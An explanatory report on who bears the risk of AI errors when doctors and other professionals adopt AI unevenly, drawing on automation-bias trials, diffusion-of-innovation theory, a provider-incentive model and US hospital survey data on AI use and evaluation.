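# Who bears the risk of AI errors when professionals adopt AI unevenly

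## How uneven adoption divides AI errors and AI benefits

Some doctors, lawyers and other professionals now use AI to help decide and document most of their cases, while others almost never use it, so the people they serve face different risks. For example, two patients might have early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can easily miss. The first patient's hospital uses software that monitors medical records and alerts doctors to possible sepsis. A correct alert can bring treatment hours sooner. But if the software misses the sepsis and the doctor relies on it, treatment can come hours later than it would have without the software. The second patient's doctor uses no such tool, so its errors can't harm that patient, but it also can't catch anything the doctor misses.

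When only one of two similar patients has a doctor who uses AI, which patient is worse off depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the doctor notices, and how much the doctor would have missed alone. The same is true of two clients with similar lawsuits when only one client's lawyer lets AI pick the relevant documents out of thousands.

### What counts as using AI

Most medical tools of this sort are clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician alerts, predictions or advice about a particular patient. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US federal office for health information technology, uses a broader definition that includes documentation templates and reference material. Much decision support is old and simple, such as drug interaction alerts, which need little more than a lookup table. The newer tools are predictive AI, which outputs a risk score,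 and generative AI, which writes text such as a visit note or a suggested diagnosis.

A hospital can own an AI tool that its doctors ignore. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025), based on interviews with 16 people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, distinguishes between an organisation's decision to buy a tool, a professional's choice to consult it, and reliance, which is the rate at which professionals replace their own first judgment with the tool's. A patient is affected by whether the doctor used the tool in their case, so adoption here means the share of a group's cases in which the professional uses an AI tool. That share can be well below the share of cases in which a tool is available. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the 44 physicians who were offered optional help from ChatGPT in a trial used it.

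Public health researchers also describe this gap, but in different terms. RE-AIM, a framework for evaluating health programmes, uses "reach" for the share of people who take part and "adoption" for the settings and staff that agree to run the programme. Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019) note in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* that researchers often confuse the two. Adoption counted by case is closer to RE-AIM's "reach".

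### Errors that AI adds and errors it fails to prevent

Suppose a patient gets the wrong drug after a doctor consults an AI tool. Using the tool harmed the patient only if the doctor would have chosen correctly without it. If the doctor would have made the mistake anyway, the tool didn't help, but it left the patient no worse off.

AI adds errors largely through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it does not flag. In the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* describes it more narrowly, as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The wider definition is better because a missing alert can also mislead. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug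 on the list. The students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios without decision support and in 8% with software that flagged it. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the danger in 78%.

The students did much worse when the software missed an alert than when they had no software at all, which suggests that the missing alerts contributed to errors rather than merely failing to prevent them. This happened even though the students had a drug reference to hand and a warning that the alerts were sometimes wrong. These were students in a simulation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experienced doctors.

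*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) scores a right decision 1 and a wrong one 0. It defines harm in a case as the expert's score without the tool minus the same expert's score with it, or zero if the result is negative. For a single patient, nobody can observe both what the doctor decided with the tool and what the same doctor would have decided without it, so calculating the rate of harm from ordinary records requires further assumptions.

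Their own example is a tool that makes the expert choose from a shortlist of answers. If the shortlist omits the right answer, an expert who would have been right alone must now be wrong, and the number of such cases is the minimum harm. To get a maximum, they assume that shortening a list never lowers experts' success rate as long as the right answer stays on it. The maximum is then the minimum plus all the cases that the expert gets wrong alone but whose right answer is on the shortlist. The range between the two can be wide. Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert gets 800 of 1,000 cases right alone. The shortlist omits the right answer in 20 of those 800 and includes it in 150 of the 200 that the expert gets wrong. The tool then harms between 20 and 170 people. A stronger assumption would fix the number at 20, but no experiment can verify it.

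Researchers can better separate the errors AI causes from those it corrects by asking the same person twice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see an AI answer with its sources, then answer again. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. A trial that gave AI to one group of physicians and withheld it from another would detect only the net gain of 87 correct answers. The method is somewhat artificial, since doctors at work don't usually commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

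### A simple count

Four quantities give a rough count of the errors that AI adds and prevents in any group of patients or clients.

| Quantity | Meaning | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Share of cases in which the professional uses AI (adoption) | Surveys of institutions and professionals |
| *e* | Share of those cases with harmful wrong advice, including a harmful silence | Measurements of one tool at several hospitals |
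| *m* | Share of the wrong advice that the professional fails to catch | Trials of professionals working with AI; surveys of who checks their tools, as an indirect sign |
| *b* | Share of AI-assisted cases in which AI prevents a human error | Trials of professionals working with and without AI |

The group's error exposure, or added errors, is *a* × *e* × *m*, the share of its cases in which wrong AI advice gets past the professional and affects the person served. Prevented errors are *a* × *b*. Forgone benefit is (1 − *a*) × *b*, the errors that AI would have prevented in cases where nobody used it.

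The net benefit is then *a* × (*b* − *e* × *m*), and AI does net harm when *e* × *m* exceeds *b*. Higher adoption makes the effect larger but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. Comparing sites that adopted AI with sites that did not can help estimate the net benefit, but not its separate parts.

For *a* × *e* × *m* to count only added errors, *e* must exclude cases the professional would have got wrong anyway. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the physicians were right and the AI wrong in 48 of the 736 answers, which makes *e* about 0.065. The physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of those 48, so *m* is about 0.35. The other six harmful reversals happened even though the AI was right. With *b* at about 0.15, the tool did far more good than harm in that experiment.

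The formula's estimate of forgone benefit also assumes that AI would have helped as often in cases where nobody used it as in cases where somebody did. If doctors mostly consult AI when they are stumped, the estimate is too high.

Public health researchers have long treated benefit as the product of coverage and effect. NCCMT's *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives*, a summary from a Canadian centre for public health methods, traces this approach to a 1996 definition of impact as reach times efficacy. The centre cautions that the precise relationship among the dimensions of the RE-AIM framework is unknown. The four-quantity count calls for similar caution because, although it helps keep the parts separate, it can't predict what will happen at a given hospital.

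### Three groups

The numbers below are invented and cover three groups of 10,000 cases each. Professionals in group A use AI heavily and check its output. Those in group B use it just as heavily but don't check it. Those in group C barely use it and don't check it either.

| Group | *a* | *e* | *m* | *b* | Added errors | Prevented errors | Forgone benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adopts and checks | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 80 | 400 | 100 |
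| B: adopts without checking | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 320 | 400 | 100 |
| C: barely adopts | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 40 | 50 | 450 |

An institution that tests a tool on its own cases (local evaluation) can lower *e* by rejecting or adjusting a tool that works badly there. A doctor who verifies advice before acting on it lowers *m*. Together, the differences in *e* and *m* give group B four times as many added errors as group A, for the same number prevented.

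Group C benefits least from AI, which prevents a net 10 errors among its patients, compared with 80 in group B and 320 in group A. Group C would look safest to anyone who counted only the errors AI adds, because it has the fewest of those.

Group C's patients would benefit most if its professionals both used AI more and got better at checking. If the professionals raised their use to 0.8 and changed nothing else, they would match group B, and their patients would face 70 fewer errors per 10,000 cases. If they kept their low use but learned to check as well as group A, there would be 30 fewer errors. Doing both would prevent 310. Each change helps much more when combined with the other. I think this is the most useful result of the arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

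Group B benefits from AI only while *e* stays below 0.10. If *e* rose from 0.08 to 0.12, the group's added errors would rise to 480 while the prevented errors stayed at 400, so its patients would do better with no AI. Group A, whose professionals miss only a quarter of the wrong advice, breaks even at 0.20. AI advice did net harm in at least one experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a value they were estimating was above or below a 25% threshold. AI advice changed 29 of 560 assessments from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. That difference of nine is too small to support firm conclusions about pathology in general.

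Real institutions seem to fall roughly into these groups. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that many poorly equipped health organisations either use no AI tools or do limited testing and monitoring. These correspond to groups C and B respectively. The article argues for public funding to help such organisations, so its description of them may not be neutral. It also cites a sepsis tool that reduced deaths in one setting and had no effect in another, which shows that *e* and *b* depend on where a tool is used as well as on the tool itself. One hospital can also be in group A for its sepsis alerts and in group C for reading skin lesions.

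*m* is not a fixed trait of the professional either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 percentage points lower when half their cases came with flawed advice. The way AI presents its answer also matters. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their own right answer 92% of the time when none of the AI's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, and 35% of the time when at least one did. Sometimes the professional has little to check the AI's output against. A legal expert told Yu and Talwalkar that defence lawyers could once cross-examine the experts who judged a defendant's risk of reoffending, but now get a score instead.

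### What the count omits

The count doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Of the nine prescribing errors that Lyell and colleagues planted, a pharmacist rated one potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. A tool that prevents ten trivial errors and adds one lethal error would still lower the count by nine. Incident records can help because they describe what happened to people after an error and sometimes who paid for it.

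The example also gives every group the same *b*, which is probably wrong. AI can't prevent more errors than professionals make, so it can help more where unaided work is weaker. If group C's patients see overstretched generalists and *b* there is 0.10, their forgone benefit doubles to 900 per 10,000. *b* also depends on the mix of tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians with and without AI and found benefits in bounded detection tasks such as reading mammograms, but not in the one trial of open-ended diagnosis. The review includes a study in which doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after AI became routine than before. If that finding holds up, heavy adoption can also harm patients in cases where the doctor doesn't use AI, and the count doesn't include that harm.

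AI errors can also reach patients whose own doctors never use AI, because another hospital's AI may have helped write their records. These patients still face some risk from AI even though *a* is zero for them. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes how AI-written text persists in a record from one visit to the next. AI can also pass on human mistakes. In simulated visits for *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two tools that listen to a consultation and write the note carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the record. This risk falls on patients who don't share their doctor's language.

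Once a false statement is in the record, other software may repeat it. In Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, one AI model inserted an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into 300 hospital records, and a second model then summarised each stay. The second model repeated the inserted diagnosis about 25% of the time when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16% of the time otherwise. Standard quality scores for the summaries barely changed. A clinician who reviewed a small sample agreed that 14 of the insertions were unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The experiment stayed within single records, so it didn't measure how often errors pass between hospitals.

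## What theories of diffusion predict

The count above treats each group's adoption as fixed, but adoption changes every year, and some groups start long after others. Since the 1940s, sociologists, doctors and economists have studied diffusion, which is how new seeds, drugs and treatments spread through a population. Their theories give some idea of whose patients and clients AI will reach first, and whether the rest will catch up. Most assume that people are better off with the new thing than without it, which may not be true of AI.

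### Who adopts first

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) gives the standard account of how a new idea spreads. One person adopts it and tells two others, who each tell two more. Adoption speeds up until about half the group has adopted the idea, then slows because adopters find fewer people who haven't heard of it. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve, and the number of new adopters each year follows a bell curve.

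Rogers divides the bell curve of adoption dates into five groups. The first 2.5% are innovators, who adopt more than two standard deviations earlier than average. Next come early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). The boundaries are a convenience, since people differ by degree. People who adopt earlier tend to have more schooling, higher status and larger farms or companies. Innovators also need enough money to absorb the losses when a new idea fails. Laggards often can't afford a failure, so they wait until they are nearly certain, and by then the innovators may have moved on to something newer. Rogers thinks this caution can be entirely rational.

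The middle of the status range may be an exception. The anthropologist Frank Cancian proposed that while an innovation is still uncertain, people of lower-middle status adopt it before people of upper-middle status because they have less to lose. Rogers found the evidence mixed.

If AI spreads this way, large and wealthy hospitals and law firms will use it first, and most of its early failures will happen there. The last places to adopt will be short of money and may get versions that others have abandoned. But the theory doesn't fit AI perfectly. Many of Rogers's innovators were farmers, who planted a new seed in their own fields and lost their own crop if it failed. A rich hospital can absorb the cost of a bad contract, but some of the harm from a bad tool falls on patients, who may not be rich and probably didn't choose the tool.

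In one of the field's most famous studies, conducted in the 1950s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel of Columbia University recorded when physicians in several communities first prescribed tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They also asked each doctor to name three friends and three colleagues with whom to discuss medical matters, according to *Galesburg Drug Study*, a description of the data from one Illinois town. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) reports that the doctors whom colleagues named most often adopted the drug substantially earlier. The obvious reading is that doctors copy each other and that well-connected doctors hear first.

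Later researchers questioned that reading. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalysed the data to ask whether doctors copy the colleagues they talk to or those whose position resembles their own. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, argued that the original study had attributed the effects of aggressive marketing to contagion. Pfizer had asked for the original study to learn whether its journal advertisements worked, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

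For AI, the two explanations imply that different people are at risk. If doctors copy colleagues, isolated doctors will adopt late and their patients will wait longer for the benefits. If sales effort drives adoption, hospitals with the same supplier, often their electronic health record (EHR) vendor, will tend to adopt at the same time and share the same tool's errors.

### Whether later groups catch up

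Julian Tudor Hart, a GP from a Welsh mining village, argued in *The Inverse Care Law* (1971) that good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most, and that the mismatch is worse where market forces are stronger. He started from the large differences in illness and death between social groups and regions in Britain. The Socialist Health Association's *A Review of the Literature* explains that he also built on Richard Titmuss's observation that people with higher incomes know how to make better use of the health service. Warren (2018), in *Julian Tudor Hart*, notes that doctors and politicians were still quoting the law more than 45 years later.

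The simplest prediction from the inverse care law is that AI adoption will be lowest where unaided care is weakest and AI could prevent the most errors. Forgone benefit would then be more unequal than adoption. But the law concerns access to good care, so it would also hold if poor patients got AI sooner than rich ones, as long as richer patients got AI with a doctor checking it. This might happen if a cheap chatbot stands in for a doctor poor patients can't get. The law therefore doesn't settle who will use AI more, though it suggests that the poor will get worse care in both cases.

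Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000), in *Explaining trends in inequities*, are more hopeful about the long run. Their inverse equity hypothesis holds that a new health programme reaches better-off families first, which widens the gap between rich and poor. The gap narrows only when the rich have gained about as much as they can and the poor start to catch up. Trends in three Brazilian child health datasets were consistent with this.

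Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, later tested the idea on births in health facilities, using 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries. The gap between rich and poor was widest when about half of all births in a country took place in a facility. In countries well below that level, the richest fifth was well ahead of everyone else. At 60% and above, the poorest fifth had typically fallen behind everyone else. If AI follows the same path, the people who need help will at first be almost everyone outside a few leading hospitals, and later a small group.

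Skinner and Staiger (2015), in *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care*, measured how much patients lose when hospitals adopt treatments late. They sorted about 3,000 US hospitals into fifths by how readily they gave heart-attack patients three effective treatments in 1994–1995: aspirin, beta blockers (cheap drugs that reduce the demands on the heart) and prompt reopening of the blocked artery. In the quickest fifth, 66% of patients got beta blockers, compared with 31% in the slowest, although a 1985 review had already found that the drugs could cut deaths by about a quarter.

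The economists then compared survival among 2.8 million patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, from 1986 to 2004. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the type of heart attack, patients at the quickest hospitals were 2.7 percentage points more likely to survive a year than those at the slowest. The slowest hospitals were roughly five to ten years behind.

Major teaching hospitals made up 45% of the quickest fifth and 6% of the slowest, so the quickest hospitals may also be better in other ways. But trials of the three treatments imply an even larger gap, of 3.9 points, so the treatments could plausibly account for all of the observed gap. Changes over time also support the link. Hospitals that moved from the slowest fifth to the quickest over the following decade gained 5.5 points in survival, while those that went the other way gained 1.5.

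The slow hospitals didn't catch up, unlike the families in Victora and colleagues' hypothesis. The spread in survival between hospitals was almost the same in 2004 as in 1986. Skinner and Staiger explain this with a model in which a new treatment appears every year and each hospital closes a fixed share *p* of its distance from best practice. A hospital then stays (1 − *p*)/*p* years behind forever, which is four years if it closes 20% of the distance each year and 19 years if it closes 5%.

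The two results are compatible. Use of a single practice, such as giving birth in a clinic, can't go above 100%, so late groups eventually approach the early ones. Heart-attack care kept gaining new treatments, and slow hospitals were late to adopt each one. AI is probably more like heart-attack care, because new tools and versions keep arriving. Two hospitals could both end up using AI in nearly every case while one stayed years behind the other in quality.

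### When the new thing can do harm

Rogers saw that researchers in his field tended to assume that everyone should adopt an innovation, and quickly. He called this pro-innovation bias and blamed it partly on the agencies that promoted innovations, which paid for much of the research. Failed innovations also leave fewer traces to study than successful ones.

His most disturbing counterexample is infant formula. In the 1960s and 1970s multinational companies advertised it to poor parents in Latin America, Africa and Asia as the choice of modern, well-off families. In many countries bottle feeding rose from 5% of babies to more than half. Formula is fine for a family with clean water and enough money to buy it. Many poor families had neither, so they diluted the powder and refilled unsterilised bottles, and many babies died of diarrhoea.

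Early adopters had used the same product safely. For AI, the equivalent of clean water might be local testing and doctors with time to check its advice. Without them, late adopters who catch up could leave their patients worse off.

Hospitals in Skinner and Staiger's data also adopted harmful treatments. By the late 1980s doctors had concluded that lidocaine, a drug for preventing dangerous heart rhythms, could increase deaths when they gave it routinely after a heart attack. About 20% of patients still got it in 1994–1995. When Skinner and Staiger added lidocaine and two kinds of heart procedure to their analysis, they found two separate tendencies, with "smart" hospitals quick to use aspirin and beta blockers and "aggressive" hospitals quick to use procedures and lidocaine. The most aggressive fifth of hospitals gave lidocaine to 32% of patients, while the least aggressive fifth gave it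 to 11%.

Survival was 2.6 points higher in the smartest fifth of hospitals than in the least smart, but only 0.9 points higher in the most aggressive fifth than in the least aggressive. A hospital with many AI tools could be smart or aggressive, because the number of tools doesn't show whether it chose them well.

Sometimes one group gets too much of a treatment while another gets too little. Medical Xpress' *Substantial inequalities in cesarean births persist in many countries* (2018) describes research suggesting that many of the richest women have caesareans without medical need, while many of the poorest can't get one in an emergency. It would be a mistake to close that gap by raising everyone to the richest women's rate.

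### Two groups and one improving tool

An invented example shows how errors could move between early and late adopters. Two groups adopt the same AI tool, and adoption in each follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−(*t* − midpoint))) in year *t*. The early group reaches 50% in year 3 and the late group in year 6. The tool gives wrong advice in 8% of uses at the start, and this rate halves every two years, to 2.8% in year 3 and 0.5% in year 8.

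| | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in year 3 | 50% | 5% |
| Cases with wrong advice in year 3 | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| Adoption in year 8 | 99% | 88% |
| Cases with wrong advice in year 8 | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| The same, if the late group still has the year-3 version | 0.50% | 2.5% |

In year 3, the early group gets wrong advice in more than ten times as many cases as the late group. The share of cases with wrong advice peaks at about 1.5% for the early group and about 0.5% for the late group, which skips the tool's worst period by waiting three years. As long as both groups use the current version, the late group's share never exceeds the early group's.

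That advantage disappears if the late group gets an old version, as has happened at hospitals that kept an outdated sepsis model. In year 8 the late group would then get wrong advice in 2.5% of its cases, which is five times the early group's share and more than the early group faced at any point.

These figures include wrong advice that professionals catch. Suppose professionals in both groups miss half of the wrong advice. If the tool also prevents a human error in 5% of uses, it does more good than harm from the first day, and the late group loses by waiting. If it prevents a human error in only 1% of uses, it does net harm until year 4. By then the early group uses it in 73% of cases and the late group in 12%, so the early group has borne most of the harm. An adoption curve therefore can't show whether early adoption is a benefit or a burden.

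The gap in adoption is widest halfway between years 4 and 5, when the early group is at 82%, the late group is at 18% and the average is 50%. Victora and colleagues found a similar pattern for births. Two S-shaped curves with a delay between them generally produce this pattern, so this part of their finding isn't strong evidence for their explanation of the delay.

### When better AI loses its supporters

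Both curves in the example climb towards 100% because nobody has a reason to hold back adoption. In *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026), a theoretical paper with no new data, doctors do have such a reason. The "gap" in the title is the difference between how much AI a health system uses and how much would be best for patients.

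Consider a radiologist who earns a fee for interpreting a chest X-ray and writing a report. The fee minus the value of the radiologist's time is the margin, θ. AI that prepares the image or takes measurements saves the practice money and leaves the paid report in place. Call these savings *B*. More capable AI can write some reports alone, and the practice then loses the margin on each of them. If *x* is the number of paid reports lost per case, the provider's gain from using AI is

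*s* = *B* − θ*x*.

AI can help a radiologist with a report before it is good enough to write one alone, because the radiologist can catch its mistakes. *B* therefore grows first and *x* later. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a fee of $100 and a margin of $50. AI becomes more capable with each row.

| Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can write alone | Savings (*B*) | Lost margin (θ*x*) | Provider gain (*s*) |
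|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | $4 | $1 | +$3 |
| 50% | 16% | $13 | $8 | +$5 |
| 84% | 50% | $21 | $25 | −$4 |
| 98% | 84% | $24 | $42 | −$18 |

At first, each improvement saves the practice more than it costs in lost reports, so providers support AI. Later improvements add little to the savings, which can't exceed $25 per case, while the losses keep growing towards $50. Providers then turn against AI, which they would never do if the possible savings were at least as large as the possible losses. They therefore support AI that mostly takes measurements for longer than they support AI that clears normal scans by itself.

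In the model, the payer, such as Medicare or a private insurer, decides what share of cases use AI. Providers can influence this decision through lobbying or advisory roles. The payer adds the providers' gain to λ times the value to patients. It extends AI to more cases until λ times the patients' benefit from the last case equals the providers' loss.

With λ at 0.75, a provider facing a $4 loss stops adopting AI when the next case would still be worth about $5 to patients. A provider facing an $18 loss stops when the next case would be worth about $24. As AI improves, adoption therefore falls further short of the level that would be best for patients, though it may still rise because better AI is also worth more to them.

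As long as providers still gain from AI, their influence pushes adoption too high. A possible example is mammography software, which spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001 even though large studies found that it didn't improve accuracy.

If the payer, rather than an independent body, also decides how often a professional must review the AI's work, it can keep providers' support for longer by requiring extra paid reviews. In the paper's example, it usually adds about one review for every six cases. This raises adoption, but patients pay for reviews that are worth less to them than they cost.

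The model makes strong assumptions: everyone knows how good the AI is, fees don't change as it improves, and providers act as one group, which keeps the savings even after AI takes over the report. If hospitals keep the savings instead, the professionals start to oppose AI earlier. The model also assumes that the provider gain is the same for every type of case. Fooken and colleagues show that without this last assumption, the gap can narrow if adoption spreads quickly into harder cases, which still need a radiologist even as AI improves.

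The model's most important assumption here is that providers earn a fee for each review. If they get a fixed payment per case, an extra review takes time and brings in nothing, so they favour AI and push for too little checking. Patients whose doctors earn fees would therefore forgo more of AI's benefits once it can write many reports alone, while those whose doctors get fixed payments would be more exposed to errors that nobody checked for. Lawyers who bill by the hour rather than by the case may face a similar choice, though the model doesn't cover them.

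Doctors can also resist autonomous AI for reasons other than fees. In 2020 two US radiology bodies told the Food and Drug Administration that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation. They argued, reasonably, that the performance of autonomous AI might be uncertain or vary between sites. Fooken and colleagues also mention that radiologists may struggle to combine AI predictions with their own judgement, and that liability law tends to favour doctors who follow standard care over those who follow an AI's recommendation.

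They answer that none of these explanations connects review requirements to how doctors are paid. That helps their case only if the requirements vary with payment, which they haven't tested. Denmark would be a good place to test this because doctors in its public hospitals earn salaries, so a radiologist there doesn't lose a fee when AI reports a normal chest X-ray. If Danish radiologists opposed this kind of AI as strongly as American radiologists who are paid per report, lost income would be a poor explanation for the opposition.

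## Surveys of who uses AI and who checks it

If AI spreads as Rogers described, large and wealthy hospitals should be using it first. Surveys of US hospitals mostly fit that prediction, but the company that supplies a hospital's record system matters more to whether it uses AI than the hospital's size or location.

Most of the national figures come from one questionnaire, which the American Hospital Association, a trade body, sends to the chief executive of every US hospital. It asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems fill it in. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the round that ran from April to September 2024. Of 4,376 non-federal general hospitals, 2,253 replied (51.5%), and 2,174 of those answered the questions on AI.

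Hospitals that don't reply tend to be smaller, more rural and independent, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Both teams therefore gave extra weight to hospitals that resembled the missing ones. Their estimates of AI use will still be too high if hospitals without AI are less inclined to fill in a form about technology.

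### Which hospitals had generative AI in 2024

The association asked hospitals whether they or their health systems used a large language model, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, inside their record systems. About a third said yes, and a quarter planned to within a year. The rest planned to do so later, had no plans or didn't know.

| Hospitals | Using generative AI | Planning to within a year |
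|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| Major teaching | 53.9% | 25.9% |
| Non-teaching | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 38.5% | 29.2% |
| Independent | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Urban | 35.5% | 28.9% |
| Rural | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| Epic customers | 48.8% | 27.1% |
| Oracle customers | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Meditech customers | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| CPSI/Evident customers | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The last four rows group hospitals by EHR vendor, and the gaps between them are the largest in the table. Epic supplies about half of US hospitals. CPSI/Evident supplies only 7%, so its 3.0% figure is imprecise, but even the top of the margin of error (6.9%) is far below Epic's figure.

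These are percentages of hospitals, not patients. Half of the hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and they were less likely to use generative AI (27%) than those with 400 or more (42%). If small, medium and large hospitals average 40, 200 and 600 beds (invented but plausible figures), then the 31.5% of hospitals that used generative AI had about 37% of the beds. Hospitals that didn't use it treated a smaller share of patients than their number suggests.

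### How much the record vendor explains

Rural hospitals tend to be smaller than urban ones and to have used less AI before, and they may buy from different vendors. Everson and colleagues used a regression to compare hospitals that were alike in these respects and estimate how much difference being rural makes by itself. The next table covers hospitals that use generative AI or plan to within a year, and the raw gaps are differences in the sum of those two shares.

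| Comparison | Raw gap (percentage points) | Gap among otherwise similar hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, compared with urban | −21 | +2 |
| Independent, compared with system member | −36 | −2 |
| Critical access, compared with other | −23 | 0 |
| Most profitable fifth, compared with the rest | +22 | +5 |
| Epic customer, compared with Oracle customer | +38 | +22 |
| Top fifth by share of Medicaid patients, compared with the rest | −6 | −5 |

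Critical access hospitals are small, usually rural hospitals with a special Medicare payment status. For them, and for rural and independent hospitals generally, the adjusted gap is too small to distinguish from zero. A rural hospital that runs Epic and already uses predictive AI is about as likely to adopt generative AI as an urban hospital that does the same. The obstacle seems more likely to be the lack of a vendor that offers ready-made tools, or of experience with similar tools, than remoteness itself.

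Adjusting for hospitals' experience with predictive AI partly explains the gap, but patients at rural hospitals are still less likely to have a doctor with these tools. The adjustment may also account for too much of the gap. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of system members, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey. If hospitals lacked predictive AI because they were independent, comparing only hospitals with the same experience of it hides part of the effect of independence.

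Huang and colleagues avoided this problem because they treated predictive AI use as the outcome to explain. They analyzed 4,055 responses from 2,562 hospitals in 2023 and 2024. With vendor, size, ownership and location held constant, system members were 27 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI, down from a raw gap of 48 points. Critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely than others to use it, and metropolitan hospitals were 4 points more likely. The vendor accounted for 21 points. Independence therefore seems to matter a lot for predictive AI, even among hospitals with similar suppliers. Generative AI may spread differently, since a hospital can add a note-writing tool without a team of data scientists, but the difference in method is enough to explain much of the disagreement.

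*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) also held the vendor constant, by looking only at hospitals that ran Epic. It measured adoption of ambient tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, using Epic's customer records from June 2025 instead of a questionnaire. Of the 2,784 hospitals, 62.6% had an ambient tool, so running Epic evidently wasn't enough to ensure adoption. After adjustment for size, finances and other traits, the rate was 65% for metropolitan hospitals and 54% for the others, 68% for the most profitable quarter of hospitals and 58% for the least profitable, and 70% for non-profit hospitals and 29% for for-profit ones.

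The 62.6% figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system had installed an ambient tool or was installing one, even if that hospital did not have it yet. This way of counting would also tend to hide differences between a system's main hospital and its outlying ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether poor patients are missing out. Hospitals with many patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, lag for some reason other than their vendor or prior use of AI, since the Medicaid row in the table barely changes with adjustment. Among hospitals that either used generative AI or planned to within a year, those with the most Medicaid patients were also 9 points less likely to have started. But in the ambient study, Epic hospitals that received extra federal payments for serving many low-income patients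 were more likely to have a tool than those that didn't (64% compared with 58%). These results only partly support Tudor Hart's inverse care law. A safety-net hospital that belongs to a large system with Epic might be better supplied than one without those advantages.

### How many hospitals test their predictive tools

In the same questionnaire, the association asked what share of the hospital's predictive models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". It asked separately about accuracy, bias (for example, more false alarms for one racial group than another) and, from 2024, monitoring after the model went into use.

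Published rates of bias checks in 2024 differ because they summarize nearly the same survey answers in different but reasonable ways. Hospitals could answer that they had checked all, most, some, few or none of their models for bias. Chang and colleagues report that 57% checked all or most of their models and 74% checked at least a few. Everson and colleagues report that 53% checked all or most, but they included about 165 more hospitals, apparently those whose predictive models sat outside the record system. Few of those hospitals seem to have checked for bias.

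| Check on predictive AI | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring in use | not asked | 58% | not asked | 79% |

The proportion of hospitals that did any checking hardly changed in a year, but the proportion that checked most of their models rose. Some of the increase could come from a change in which hospitals replied, since the response rate fell from 58% to 51%.

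The table also helps interpret the most widely reported study of the subject, which Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using the 2023 answers. MedTech Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and that 61% of those users evaluated them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) put in-house evaluation at 44%. The 61% and 44% line up with the 2023 figures for accuracy and bias respectively, and both are shares of the hospitals that used predictive models. Only about 29% of all hospitals used such models and checked most of them for bias.

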